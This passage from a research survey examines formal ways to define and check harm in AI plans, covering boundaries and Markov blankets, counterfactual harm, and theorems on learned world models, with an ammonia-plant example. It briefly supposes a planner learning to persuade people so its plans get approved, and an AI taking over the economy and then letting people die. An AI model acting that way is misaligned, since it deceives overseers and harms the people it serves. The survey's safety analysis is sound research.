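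Critch offered the measure as part of a definition of living systems, not as a finished safety rule. In a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Dalrymple later gave a definition that handles these cases better. It starts from a simplified model of a person, in which the world affects her only through the usual channels. An action pierces her boundary if it makes this model predict worse than one that allows for direct influences. The gas would now count as an intrusion even when it was certain, because a model of an ordinary resident at home wouldn't predict her collapse.

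However, somebody now has to supply that model of how people ordinarily perceive, move and respond. It is a model of humans, and most of it concerns their behaviour.

### Which harms cross the boundary

The verdicts in the table come mostly from Dalrymple's comments and the discussions around them. The right-hand column applies the division into location, body, behaviour and preferences.

| Case | Does it cross the boundary? | What the rule's users must know |
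|---|---|---|
| Violence | Yes | Location, and enough about bodies to tell a stab from a handshake |
| Pandemics | Yes | Body: which things that enter it cause disease |
| Cancer | No, it arises inside | Body, to recognise cancers with an outside cause |
| Surgery | Yes, with consent | Preferences, or a record of the patient's decision |
| Breath, alcohol and toxins | In degrees | Body: how much does harm |
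| Loss of clean air, water or food | Needs a separate rule | Body and location: what people need, and where |
| Sealing someone's house in concrete | Probably | Behaviour: where people can usually go |
| Advertising | Usually not | Behaviour, and perhaps beliefs |

The boundary rule is harder to apply to pandemics than to violence. One commenter pointed out that a virus usually doesn't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell takes it in, as it does nutrients. Viruses and nutrients differ in what they do once inside, so the rule has to include some physiology.

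Dalrymple accepted that his system probably couldn't stop people dying of cancer, because the disease develops inside the boundary and treating it would mean reaching in. But some cancers begin when radiation crosses the boundary, and the tumour may not appear until years later. By then, a rule couldn't distinguish the few cancers caused by radiation from the many with other causes, so it would have to limit exposure to radiation instead.

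Small exposures cause a similar problem. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), an online dialogue with Dalrymple, asked whether the carbon dioxide in his breath violates someone else's boundary, and whether a little ethanol does, or a lot. A rule against any crossing would stop people from sharing a room, but if the rule allows small crossings, toxicologists have to set the threshold, as they did for ammonia.

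Dalrymple said that destroying someone's food sources would almost surely not pierce their boundary. He therefore wanted separate goals for clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. People have to know what bodies need to survive in order to write these goals. He also said that withholding a cure from a dying person is "definitely not" a violation, because it is an omission.

The example of the concrete house shows how much the later definition relies on habits. Dalrymple thought sealing the house would probably count as an intrusion, because people can normally walk to a nearby street and a model of them would predict that they can. If the occupant was already effectively imprisoned, adding more concrete would cause no further prediction error. The rule therefore protects a prisoner less than a free person from the same act.

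He called advertising a weak point of the concept. Ordinary adverts are part of normal life, so a model of normal life already includes their effects, even the bad ones. He suggested two ways to prevent psychological harm from a superhuman AI. One is to stop it communicating with people at all, by having less capable AIs reject any proposed action that could be read as a message. The other is to apply a formal criterion for deception, which requires modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world.

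The ban would suit a science-only AI much better, because the planner wouldn't need to know anything about minds. But the supervising AIs would need to understand messages, and the ban would also stop the AI at the ammonia plant from sounding the siren.

Other critics described ways to harm someone without crossing her boundary, such as isolating her or hurting people she loves. A wider boundary could include her family and property, but then everyone would constantly cross everyone else's boundary. One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* argued that the rule would then turn into a theory of implied consent.

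### Can physics alone pick out a person?

The examples so far have assumed that the AI knows where the people are. The more ambitious hope is that it could find them by looking for Markov blankets in a physical description of the world. A science-only AI could then protect people without anyone telling it what a person is.

In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski set out an objection that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment. If a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of these regions always contains the grasshopper and nothing else. Demski concluded that the model needs a variable that represents the grasshopper wherever it goes. To build that model, however, someone must first identify the grasshopper.

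Demski later withdrew the claim that moving agents can't have blankets, since a blanket doesn't have to be a fixed set of regions. It can consist of quantities such as the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is. But an AI would still need a way to find the skin, and John Wentworth, who had suggested this more general kind of blanket, agreed that the simplest version lacks some information about where the agent is.

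Too many things also have Markov blankets. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) treats the surface of a cup as one, so an AI that protected every blanket would have to protect cups. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that even a living agent has no unique or fixed boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) offers a way to sort blankets, classing things as the same type if their boundaries have the same statistics. Perhaps someone could show such a system a few people and let it find the rest, but they would still have to identify the first few themselves.

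Attempts to find or test boundaries have had mixed results. In *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025), Gunnar Zarncke describes a program he wrote that groups variables sharing a lot of information, then tests whether a blanket separates each group from everything else, allowing a small leak. He ran it on simulated data from a few simple agents, and it quickly merged agents into one when they interacted or shared resources. By the same reasoning, several solar panels that respond identically to sunlight would count as a single agent.

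This would be a serious fault in a safety rule, because the residents of a town interact and share resources all day, and the rule has to protect each of them. The method also needs data about what happens inside the agents, which it can't get for humans, and it doesn't yet find agents in real-world data.

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated a system much simpler than a person, a chemical reaction whose round spots grow, divide, compete for a substance they consume, and die. He then measured how strongly the inside of a spot and its surroundings depend on each other, using the same kind of quantity as Critch's formula.

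Taking into account the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge increased this dependence by 73%, whereas it would have reduced the dependence to almost nothing if the flow acted as a blanket. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so anyone who knows the flow and the concentration inside can infer something about the concentration outside. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge instead, the dependence fell by only 19%.

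A band of the surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the spot from everything beyond it, as it would in any field where influences travel only a short way. The result shows that a visible edge may not be a blanket, but the spots may still have one, because Pearson used average concentrations and particular choices of boundary. He also had to find the spots first with ordinary image-processing software.

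In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple said that he mainly intends people to help create the list of objects in the AI's world model, so he doesn't depend on physics alone. The boundaries could then be a layer of interpretation on top. This seems right for the ammonia plant, because engineers can label the residents in the verifier's world model without showing the planner the labels. But the mathematics would then check only what reaches people whom somebody had already labeled.

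### Consent

A surgeon removing a tumour cuts through the patient's skin, so an AI that strictly protected boundaries would stop the operation. Dalrymple raised this example himself, and his answer was "boundary protocols", an idea he attributed to Critch, in which people agree on ways to open their boundaries to each other. He thought these protocols would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematical details.

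Critch hints at what these might look like with an example in which two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex hasn't violated Bailey's boundary, because the exchange followed Bailey's rule for making decisions. To apply this test to people, an AI would have to predict their decisions or wait for them to decide.

Waiting for consent requires much less knowledge. If a patient signs a form, the hospital can record her consent, and the AI only has to check the record. Her preferences determine the result, but no machine has to model them because she makes the decision herself.

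Asking for consent works less well when a patient arrives unconscious, because someone must judge what she would have wanted. It is also impractical for a risk that many people share. If venting a tank slightly raises the ammonia over a town of 20,000, the company can't collect 20,000 signatures each time, and one refusal would stop the plant. Some public body would have to decide for everyone, as regulators do when they set an exposure limit.

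A more serious problem arises if the planner writes the request for consent and the company trains the planner on the verifier's decisions. The planner could then get more plans approved by learning to persuade people, as it could with the wording of the siren message, so someone else should write the request.

### What a list of prohibitions permits

Some critics argue that no finite list of prohibitions can guarantee a good future, or even survival. In one of their scenarios, an AI takes over the whole economy and waits until people can no longer run it themselves. The AI then stops maintaining the machines, and people die even though it never touched them. A defender of boundaries replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This reply applies only if the AI made such a promise, and it extends the boundary well beyond the body.

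A critic in the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* argued more broadly that closing every gap humans can find in the definition wouldn't protect someone an AI already wants to hurt, because a cleverer AI could find others. The critic compared it to keeping an AI in a box by sealing the holes people have noticed. This is a good reason not to rely on the rule to stop a hostile system, but a weaker reason not to use the rule to check the plans of an AI that has no such aim.

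Dalrymple's hypothesis says only that humanity would probably survive, so objections about a dull or unjust future don't refute it. The scenario with the abandoned machines would refute it if the rule protected only boundaries, because stopping the maintenance is an omission and omissions don't count as piercing. But the guarantee of people's previous standard of living would forbid stopping the maintenance. To check that guarantee, the verifier would need to know how well people lived before and whether they still have the resources to live that way.

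## Formal definitions of harm and what they need to know about a person

A rule that protects boundaries counts a surgeon's cut as an intrusion even if it saves the patient's life. In 2022, two groups of researchers proposed definitions of harm that depend on whether someone ends up worse off. The inputs to each definition show how much knowledge of a person it requires.

### Worse off than under a default action

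Richens and colleagues introduce their definition of harm with two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. So 80% of patients survive with either drug. The table shows what happens to 100 patients if the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered untreated and those who wouldn't.

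| Patients who | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without the drug | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of the drug | 30 | 40 |
| Die with or without the drug | 20 | 10 |
| Die only because of the drug | 0 | 10 |

An AI that compares survival rates can't distinguish the drugs, though Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first. Their formula distinguishes them by comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action:

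> Harm = sum over y* of P(y* given what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the person's actual outcome, y* is an outcome they might have had under the default action, and U measures how good an outcome is for them. The formula counts only cases where the default would have been better. To predict an action's harm, the AI averages this figure over the action's possible outcomes. If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first drug and 0.1 for the second.

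Benefit has a matching formula, and benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility. This gain is 0.3 for both drugs, so an AI that maximises expected utility has no reason to choose the safer one. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract the harm again, multiplied by a factor λ. With λ = 1, the second drug's score falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while the first drug's stays at 0.8.

The users of the formula choose the default action. In a drug trial it might be a placebo, and in judging a negligent doctor it might be the standard treatment. In ARIA's example the default was doing nothing, so an AI that mishandled an overheating tank did not count as having done harm. If the default were the ammonia plant's standard emergency procedure, any resident that procedure would have saved would count as harmed, but someone would have to predict how well the staff would have carried it out.

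This approach differs from general caution. In another example, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100, and her AI assistant knows a trade that would certainly add $10. An AI that penalises uncertainty never makes the trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment and gives her back $80. It treats market swings as if it had caused them. Similarly, if the company penalised an AI for every death in the town, whatever the cause, the AI would have a reason to stop residents climbing ladders.

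Richens and colleagues tested their formula on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a dose-response model from earlier clinical trials. The dose that improved symptoms most on average was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Accepting 2% less improvement reduced expected harm by 90%, and accepting 0.2% less halved it.

However, the harm was already small. With the paper's parameters, the formula gives about 0.005 points of harm on the symptom scale at the higher dose, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. It counts only worse symptoms as harm, so the result leaves out side effects.

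Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about any score that depends only on actions and their outcomes, such as a penalty for each death. Under mild conditions, such a score will fail after some change in the environment, meaning that the AI's best-scoring action can cause more harm than another action that is at least as good on average, even if the AI retrains. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a change is, so it is a weak reason to abandon death counts at a particular plant.

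### Causing an outcome below a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. By their definition, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person's outcome is worse than the default level.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

In one example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence. This injures Bob, but much less severely than hitting the other car would have. They give Bob a utility of 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the default utility is 1, Bob's outcome is below the default.

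Beckers and colleagues' test for what caused the injury lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine an alternative. The car never hit the stationary car, so we keep that fact and imagine that it hadn't hit the fence either. Bob would then have been uninjured, so steering into the fence harmed him. They also define *strict harm*, which excludes cases where the alternative would actually have turned out worse. Doing nothing would have been worse for Bob, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

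Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he's right, and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Whether the car harmed Bob therefore depends on how well he drives and on which options the modeller included.

If doing nothing is the default action, Richens and colleagues' basic formula gives zero harm to Bob and a benefit of 0.5. The formula also has trouble when two dangers overlap. Suppose a leak from the plant kills a resident a minute before gas from a crashed lorry would have killed her. She would have died anyway, so the formula gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues can avoid this by holding fixed the fact that the second gas cloud didn't kill her. Richens and colleagues have a version that ignores the leak's effect on the second danger, but somebody has to choose which effects to ignore.

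Each group has examples that it thinks the other gets wrong. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the recommended drug is also the default, this isn't harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should be no treatment.

Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to their own test, in which an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, but the test allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, and the officer then counts as having harmed him. This seems wrong, and it would be a flaw in a rule for an AI that can't save everyone.

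*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers and colleagues, compares an action with every available alternative instead of a single default. In the drug example, 20 of 100 patients die on each drug. If the traits that determine each patient's response are independent, 16 of the 20 who die on one drug would have lived on the other. The two drugs are therefore equally harmful by this measure, before any of the weighting that the paper allows. Richens and colleagues accept such a comparison for a doctor who can see which drug would work for each patient, but not as a general measure of a drug's dangers.

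### Which inputs people can fix in advance

Neither definition specifies what is good for a person or what that person is entitled to expect. This table groups the inputs that users have to supply for one or both definitions.

| Input | Kind of knowledge | Can the rule's writers fix it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the person if the AI acts | Location, body and often behaviour | Partly, since people move and towns grow |
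| What would have happened otherwise | The same, including how staff would have acted | Partly |
| How the two outcomes go together in one person | Mostly body | Usually only as a range |
| How good each outcome is | Preferences | Yes, as a table of scores |
| The default action or level | What people may reasonably expect | Yes, for situations they foresee |
| Which alternatives and causes count | A judgement about responsibility | Yes |
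| How much more harm weighs than benefit | A value judgement | Yes |

This division is convenient for a science-only AI. The evaluative inputs are the easiest to turn into constants, so no machine has to model what the residents want. The inputs that need updating are mostly about where people are and how their bodies work, and this information is less useful for manipulating them than knowing what they want.

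Constants can still go out of date or apply in the wrong place. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. They think it reasonable to say that this harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but they think it doesn't harm him in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The two cases have the same causes and utilities, so an AI would need to know the local custom to tell them apart.

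### From counting deaths to measuring wellbeing

A death count requires the least information about preferences. Whoever defines it only has to decide that death is bad and that every death counts equally. An injury scale also ranks non-fatal outcomes, which doctors can often do without asking the patients. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another, and many decisions depend on the size of that difference.

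*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows why with an invented tuberculosis example. Six outcomes run from death within a year, through two drug-resistant forms of the disease and a latent form, to a cure with side effects and a cure without them. Without treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent form. On strong antibiotics, half get the more resistant form and half recover with side effects. On weak antibiotics, five sixths get the less resistant form and one sixth recover without side effects.

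| Measure | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within a year | 1 in 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score, outcomes numbered 1 to 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average with scores 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Average with scores 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The last two sets of scores rank the outcomes the same way but rank the treatments in opposite orders. To choose between the treatments, somebody has to decide how bad it is to live with a resistant infection, and doctors can't settle that by learning more about tuberculosis.

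Health economists often use the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) for such decisions. It multiplies each year of life by a weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. One way to estimate the weights is to ask people how many healthy years they would consider as good as ten years with a particular condition.

Suppose an ammonia leak damages the lungs of a resident who would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years. If the weight for her condition is 0.8 and she lives just as long, she loses 8 QALYs, and five such injuries are as bad as one death at her age. If the weight is 0.95, she loses 2 QALYs, and twenty such injuries are as bad as one death. A planner choosing between a small risk of death and a larger risk of lung damage could make the opposite choice depending on the weight.

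The weights usually describe an average person, so the verifier can store them as a table. The table will be wrong for a professional singer, who may lose much more than an office worker from the same injury. Unlike a death count, QALYs give less weight to the deaths of people with few years left, such as the nursing home residents who died after the Fukushima evacuation. QALYs also measure only health, so they would miss the ruined fishery. To include that loss, the company would need to know what local residents' work meant to them as well as how much money they lost.

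### Nobody can observe both outcomes

Statisticians object that the central quantity in these definitions can't be observed. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody can see both outcomes. The figure of 10 deaths caused by the second drug depends on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of natural recovery.

One reply is that data can still limit the answer. If L₀ is the share who survive without treatment and L₁ the share who survive with it, then:

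> max(0, L₀ − L₁) ≤ share killed by the treatment ≤ min(L₀, 1 − L₁)

For both drugs, the survival rate is 0.5 without treatment (L₀) and 0.8 with it (L₁), so the treatment kills between 0% and 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues suggest the cautious approach of using the upper limit when the true figure is unknown. But that limit is 20% for both drugs, so identifying the one that kills nobody requires knowledge of how the drugs work, not only their survival rates.

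Information about individual patients can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) calculates the limits separately for patients with different characteristics and then combines them. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) derives limits by dividing patients into groups. Suppose a genetic test identifies the 20% of patients who are allergic to the second drug. All of them die if they take it, and half would have lived untreated, so the drug kills exactly 10% of all patients. This more precise estimate requires a more detailed model of patients' bodies.

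But the test also makes the definition less necessary, since doctors can stop giving the drug to allergic patients. Sarvet and Stensrud make a similar point in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024). They show that if the data give a single positive figure for harm, then among patients who would have chosen the same treatment, either nobody could be harmed or nobody could benefit, which makes the decision for each group easy.

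The objection matters much less for an ordinary casualty constraint, because most people near a plant are safe by default. If a resident has a 0.01% chance of injury without the plan and a 0.1% chance with it, the chance that the plan injures her is between 0.09% and 0.1%. The range is wide mainly when people are already in danger, as in a hospital or during an evacuation.

Overseers may also be able to apply such limits to an AI's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to use an AI's behaviour to estimate a range for the harm it expects a decision to cause. This could help overseers check whether a planner expects its proposals to hurt anyone.

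### Should harm count for more than benefit?

Sawant and Stensrud argue that avoiding counterfactual harm can make doctors' treatment choices circular. In their tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that updated its standard treatment after each comparison could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

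The rule they criticise counts how many people end up worse off but ignores how much each person loses. Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of each loss and, with a fixed default action, gives every treatment a single score, so it can't rank treatments in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which doesn't require guessing what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. But that method can't distinguish the two drugs in the first example. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the individual comparison and extends it to AIs that make a series of decisions, measuring both the share of people harmed and the size of their losses.

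In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) object to giving harm extra weight. In their example, a player has a gun with one bullet in six chambers and may switch to a gun with one bullet in seven. Switching is obviously better. If the results of the two guns are independent, there are 42 equally likely combinations, and switching saves the player in 6 and kills them in 5. Under a rule that gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a life saved, the player should therefore keep the more dangerous gun.

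Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest comparing the player's chance of survival with each gun before applying the extra weight, which gives the right answer. They contrast the guns with two snakebite antidotes that fail in people with different genetic conditions, one affecting a sixth of patients and the other a seventh. The odds are the same as with the guns, but switching antidotes would sacrifice particular people whom the old one would have saved, so extra caution is easier to defend.

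Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the extra weight in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that it is consistent with the standard axioms of rational choice if the decision-maker ranks complete descriptions of what would happen under every option, but they accept that it can look inconsistent to someone who considers only actual outcomes. They also apply the numbers from the roulette example to a judge deciding whether to impose bail, which would prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants but cause the rearrest of 12%. A judge might reasonably care more about the harm the court causes than about the crimes it prevents.

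Suppose the company can replace a valve at the ammonia plant with one that fails slightly less often, and the failures are independent. A verifier that gives extra weight to harm might reject the better valve, because in some cases the old one would have held and the new one would have failed. It should compare the residents' overall risks. But switching to a chemical that is safer for most people and more dangerous for those with asthma would make particular residents worse off. To apply the right test, the verifier needs information about whether the risk comes from chance equipment failures or from differences between people's bodies.

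## Theorems on when an agent must learn a model of its surroundings

A definition of harm shows what somebody has to know about people, but not whether the planner has to know it. Even if the company leaves people out of the planner's design, the planner may have to learn about them to obey the rule well. Several theorems establish when an agent that performs well must have learned how its surroundings behave.

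### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to a system to control the outcome, such as an airport's control tower. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes their entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds in the same way when the system does the same thing. Its response is therefore a function of what the system does, and they call this function a model of the system.

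This result is much weaker than the title suggests. The function can be constant, so a controller that shuts every valve no matter what happens could count as a model of the plant. Predictable outcomes also needn't be good, so a plant that leaked every day without fail would be perfectly regulated by this definition. Conant and Ashby accept that some equally successful regulators aren't models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

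John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2023) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original proof shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that works out the system's state and then chooses a response, not that it works out the state internally. His modified theorem gives conditions under which it must.

### Adapting when conditions change

Jonathan Richens, whose definition of harm the previous section described, has since worked on two stronger theorems at Google DeepMind. The first is in Richens and Everitt (2024). *Robust agents learn causal world models* describes the surroundings as a set of variables that affect one another. The agent makes one decision, which affects its score but none of the other variables that determine the score. Then something changes, for example when somebody fixes one of the variables or adds noise to it. The agent knows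 what has changed, but it can't retrain.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent chooses optimally under every such change and every random mixture of changes, its choices reveal a complete causal model of everything that affects its score. This holds for almost all problems of this kind, and the model includes causes the agent never observes.

The proof recovers the agent's model by finding the mixtures of interventions at which its best choice switches. Suppose an AI at the ammonia plant decides whether to vent a tank. Venting scores 1 if the residents are indoors and −3 if they are outdoors, and waiting scores 0, so the AI should vent only if the chance that they are outdoors is below 1/4. We want to know the AI's estimate of that chance on a sunny day, but we can only observe its choices. So we ask what it would do if a safety drill kept everyone indoors with some probability, and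 we raise that probability from zero. Suppose the AI switches from waiting to venting when the drill's probability passes 1/2. At that point the drill has halved the chance that residents are outdoors to 1/4, so the AI's original estimate must have been 1/2. We can repeat this for a rainy day to learn how the weather affects whether people go out.

An agent that scores slightly below the best possible reveals an approximate model. When the shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the model. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how the errors depended on the agent's shortfall.

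The theorem has two limits that matter for safety rules. It covers only variables that affect the score, so if the AI's score depended on the gas at the fence and not on the residents, the AI wouldn't have to learn anything about the residents. The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best in all conditions. If venting scored less than waiting even with everyone indoors, the AI could always wait, and it wouldn't have to learn about the residents in that case either.

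The theorem doesn't apply directly to an AI that runs a plant, because such an AI changes its surroundings all the time. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to that case but don't prove it.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act repeatedly. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

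The agent receives goals made of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. A goal can offer a choice between several sequences of steps. The theorem assumes the agent is competent, meaning its chance of success for every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

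Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate the probability P of any transition between states, with an error of at most:

> √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof shows how to do it. Suppose a valve sticks with probability 0.3 each time the AI closes it. We give the AI a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- Press the green button, then close the valve ten times and have it stick at most k times.
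- Press the red button, then close the valve ten times and have it stick more than k times.

The agent's first button press shows which option it has chosen. If k is 2, the green option has a 38% chance of success and the red option 62%, so a perfect agent presses red. If k is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it presses green. The switch at 3 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 0.3. A less capable agent gives a less precise estimate, because if it only has to achieve 60% of the best possible chance, it may press green when k is 2.

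Ten closings require a goal of depth 21, and the formula limits the error to about 0.14 for a perfect agent. With 100 closings, the depth is 201 and the limit is about 0.05. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success at depth 201 has the same error limit as a perfect agent at depth 21. Agents that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned a lot about their surroundings, even if they often fail.

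But casualty rules are mostly about rare events, and for these the theorem guarantees much less. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the probability itself. A perfect agent would need goals of depth 20,000 to bring that limit down to the size of the probability. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited competence may not have to learn some rare transitions at all. A planner could therefore be very capable by this standard and still not have learned about the accident the rule is meant to prevent.

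The theorem also exempts agents that consider only the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach its goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove this with a world in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

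### Tests and extensions

Richens and colleagues ran their experiment in random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then used a simpler version of their method to recover the probabilities. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average.

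This is good evidence that the method works even when agents are imperfect. It is little evidence on whether agents without an explicit model develop one anyway, because these agents planned with a model they had learned, although the method had no access to it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their surroundings. For random agents, δ has to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always gets at least half the best possible chance, and its choices don't show which option is likelier. The estimates are also less precise. For the sticking valve with 100 closings and δ = 0.2, the limit on the error rises from about 0.05 to about 0.08. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than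 the original theorem assumes.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops language models that simulate an agent's environment, cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. This claim is fair for agents that can pursue long and varied goals. But a planner at a chemical plant might have only a few kinds of task, so we need to examine what knowledge each task and rule requires.

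### Two rules in a world with four cells

Neither theorem is about safety rules, so the following example is an application of their ideas and not a result from the papers. A robot carries parts from a store to a bench in this small grid:

| | |
|---|---|
| Store | A |
| B | Bench |

Each trip takes two steps and goes through A or B, and the robot returns to the store through a tunnel. A walker is always in A or B as well. Two things are uncertain at each step:

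- The robot steers badly and ends up in the wrong one of the two cells with probability e = 0.1.
- The walker moves to the other cell with probability m = 0.3, whatever the robot does.

If the robot and the walker end up in the same cell, the robot injures her. The example assumes she recovers before the next trip because the 2025 theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, which a death would make impossible. The theorem doesn't cover the goal of never injuring her, but it does cover the goal of not injuring her on any of the next n steps.

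Suppose the walker is in A when a trip begins. If the rule is "never enter cell A", the robot should aim for B. It then has a 90% chance of obeying the rule, wherever the walker moves.

If the rule is "never injure the walker", they do:

> Chance of injury if the robot aims for B = e + m(1 − 2e)

With these numbers it is 34% for B and 66% for A, so the robot should again choose B. But if the walker moved with probability 0.6, the figures would be 58% for B and 42% for A, and the robot should aim for A, the cell she is standing in.

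| The robot's tasks | Revealed under "never enter A" | Revealed under "never injure the walker" |
|---|---|---|
| A single trip | e is below 1/2 | m is below 1/2, if we know that e is |
| Long either-or goals about how often it breaks the rule | The value of e | The chance of injury, which gives m if we know e |
| Every possible goal, including goals about the walker alone | e and m | e and m |

The first row is consistent with the exemption for agents that consider only the next step. We can learn something about the walker from a single choice only because we already know how the steering works, and the theorem doesn't assume that knowledge.

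For the second row, we use the same method as for the valve, counting only trips that begin with the walker in A and the robot aiming for B. After 100 such trips, a perfect agent's choices give e to within about 0.03 under the first rule and the chance of injury to within about 0.05 under the second.

The bottom row is the theorem itself. An agent that is competent at every goal must be competent at goals such as "see the walker change cells on at most three of the next ten trips", so it must have learned how she moves. It needs this model because of its range of goals, and would still need it if a keep-out zone replaced the casualty constraint. The choice of rule matters only for a planner with a narrower range of tasks.

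The casualty rule alone also doesn't force the robot to learn anything. A robot that stays in the store obeys both rules perfectly without knowing anything. It needs to know about the walker only because it has been asked to deliver the parts.

### How a planner can obey without learning about people

A casualty constraint therefore forces the planner to learn how people behave only if the best action depends on what people do, the tasks vary enough to expose that dependence, and the planner itself has to make the right choice. Designers can try to remove any of these conditions.

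With a wide safety margin, the robot's best route no longer depends on m. Suppose the company builds a footbridge that takes the robot from the store to the bench in four steps without meeting the walker. If there is no deadline, the robot should use the bridge whatever m is, so it has no reason to learn m. The bridge adds two steps to every trip. It works for any behaviour its designers allowed for, like a worst-case bound on how hard another driver brakes.

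Under a compromise, the robot needs to know m only roughly. If the company lets it use the short route when m is below 0.1, the robot has to recognise very predictable walkers, but it doesn't have to distinguish an m of 0.3 from one of 0.6. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

A fixed set of tasks also limits what the planner has to learn. A robot that only ever works with this walker can follow the habit "go to the cell she isn't in". This habit implies only that she usually stays put. But if a colleague who moves with probability 0.6 replaces her, the robot will injure the colleague on 58% of trips that begin this way, when it could have limited this to 42%. Richens and Everitt study this situation, in which a planner has to cope with changes in people's behaviour and so must know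 how that behaviour affects the result. The company can keep this knowledge out of the planner by never varying people's behaviour in training, but then it has to either make sure that their behaviour doesn't vary in reality or retrain the planner when it does.

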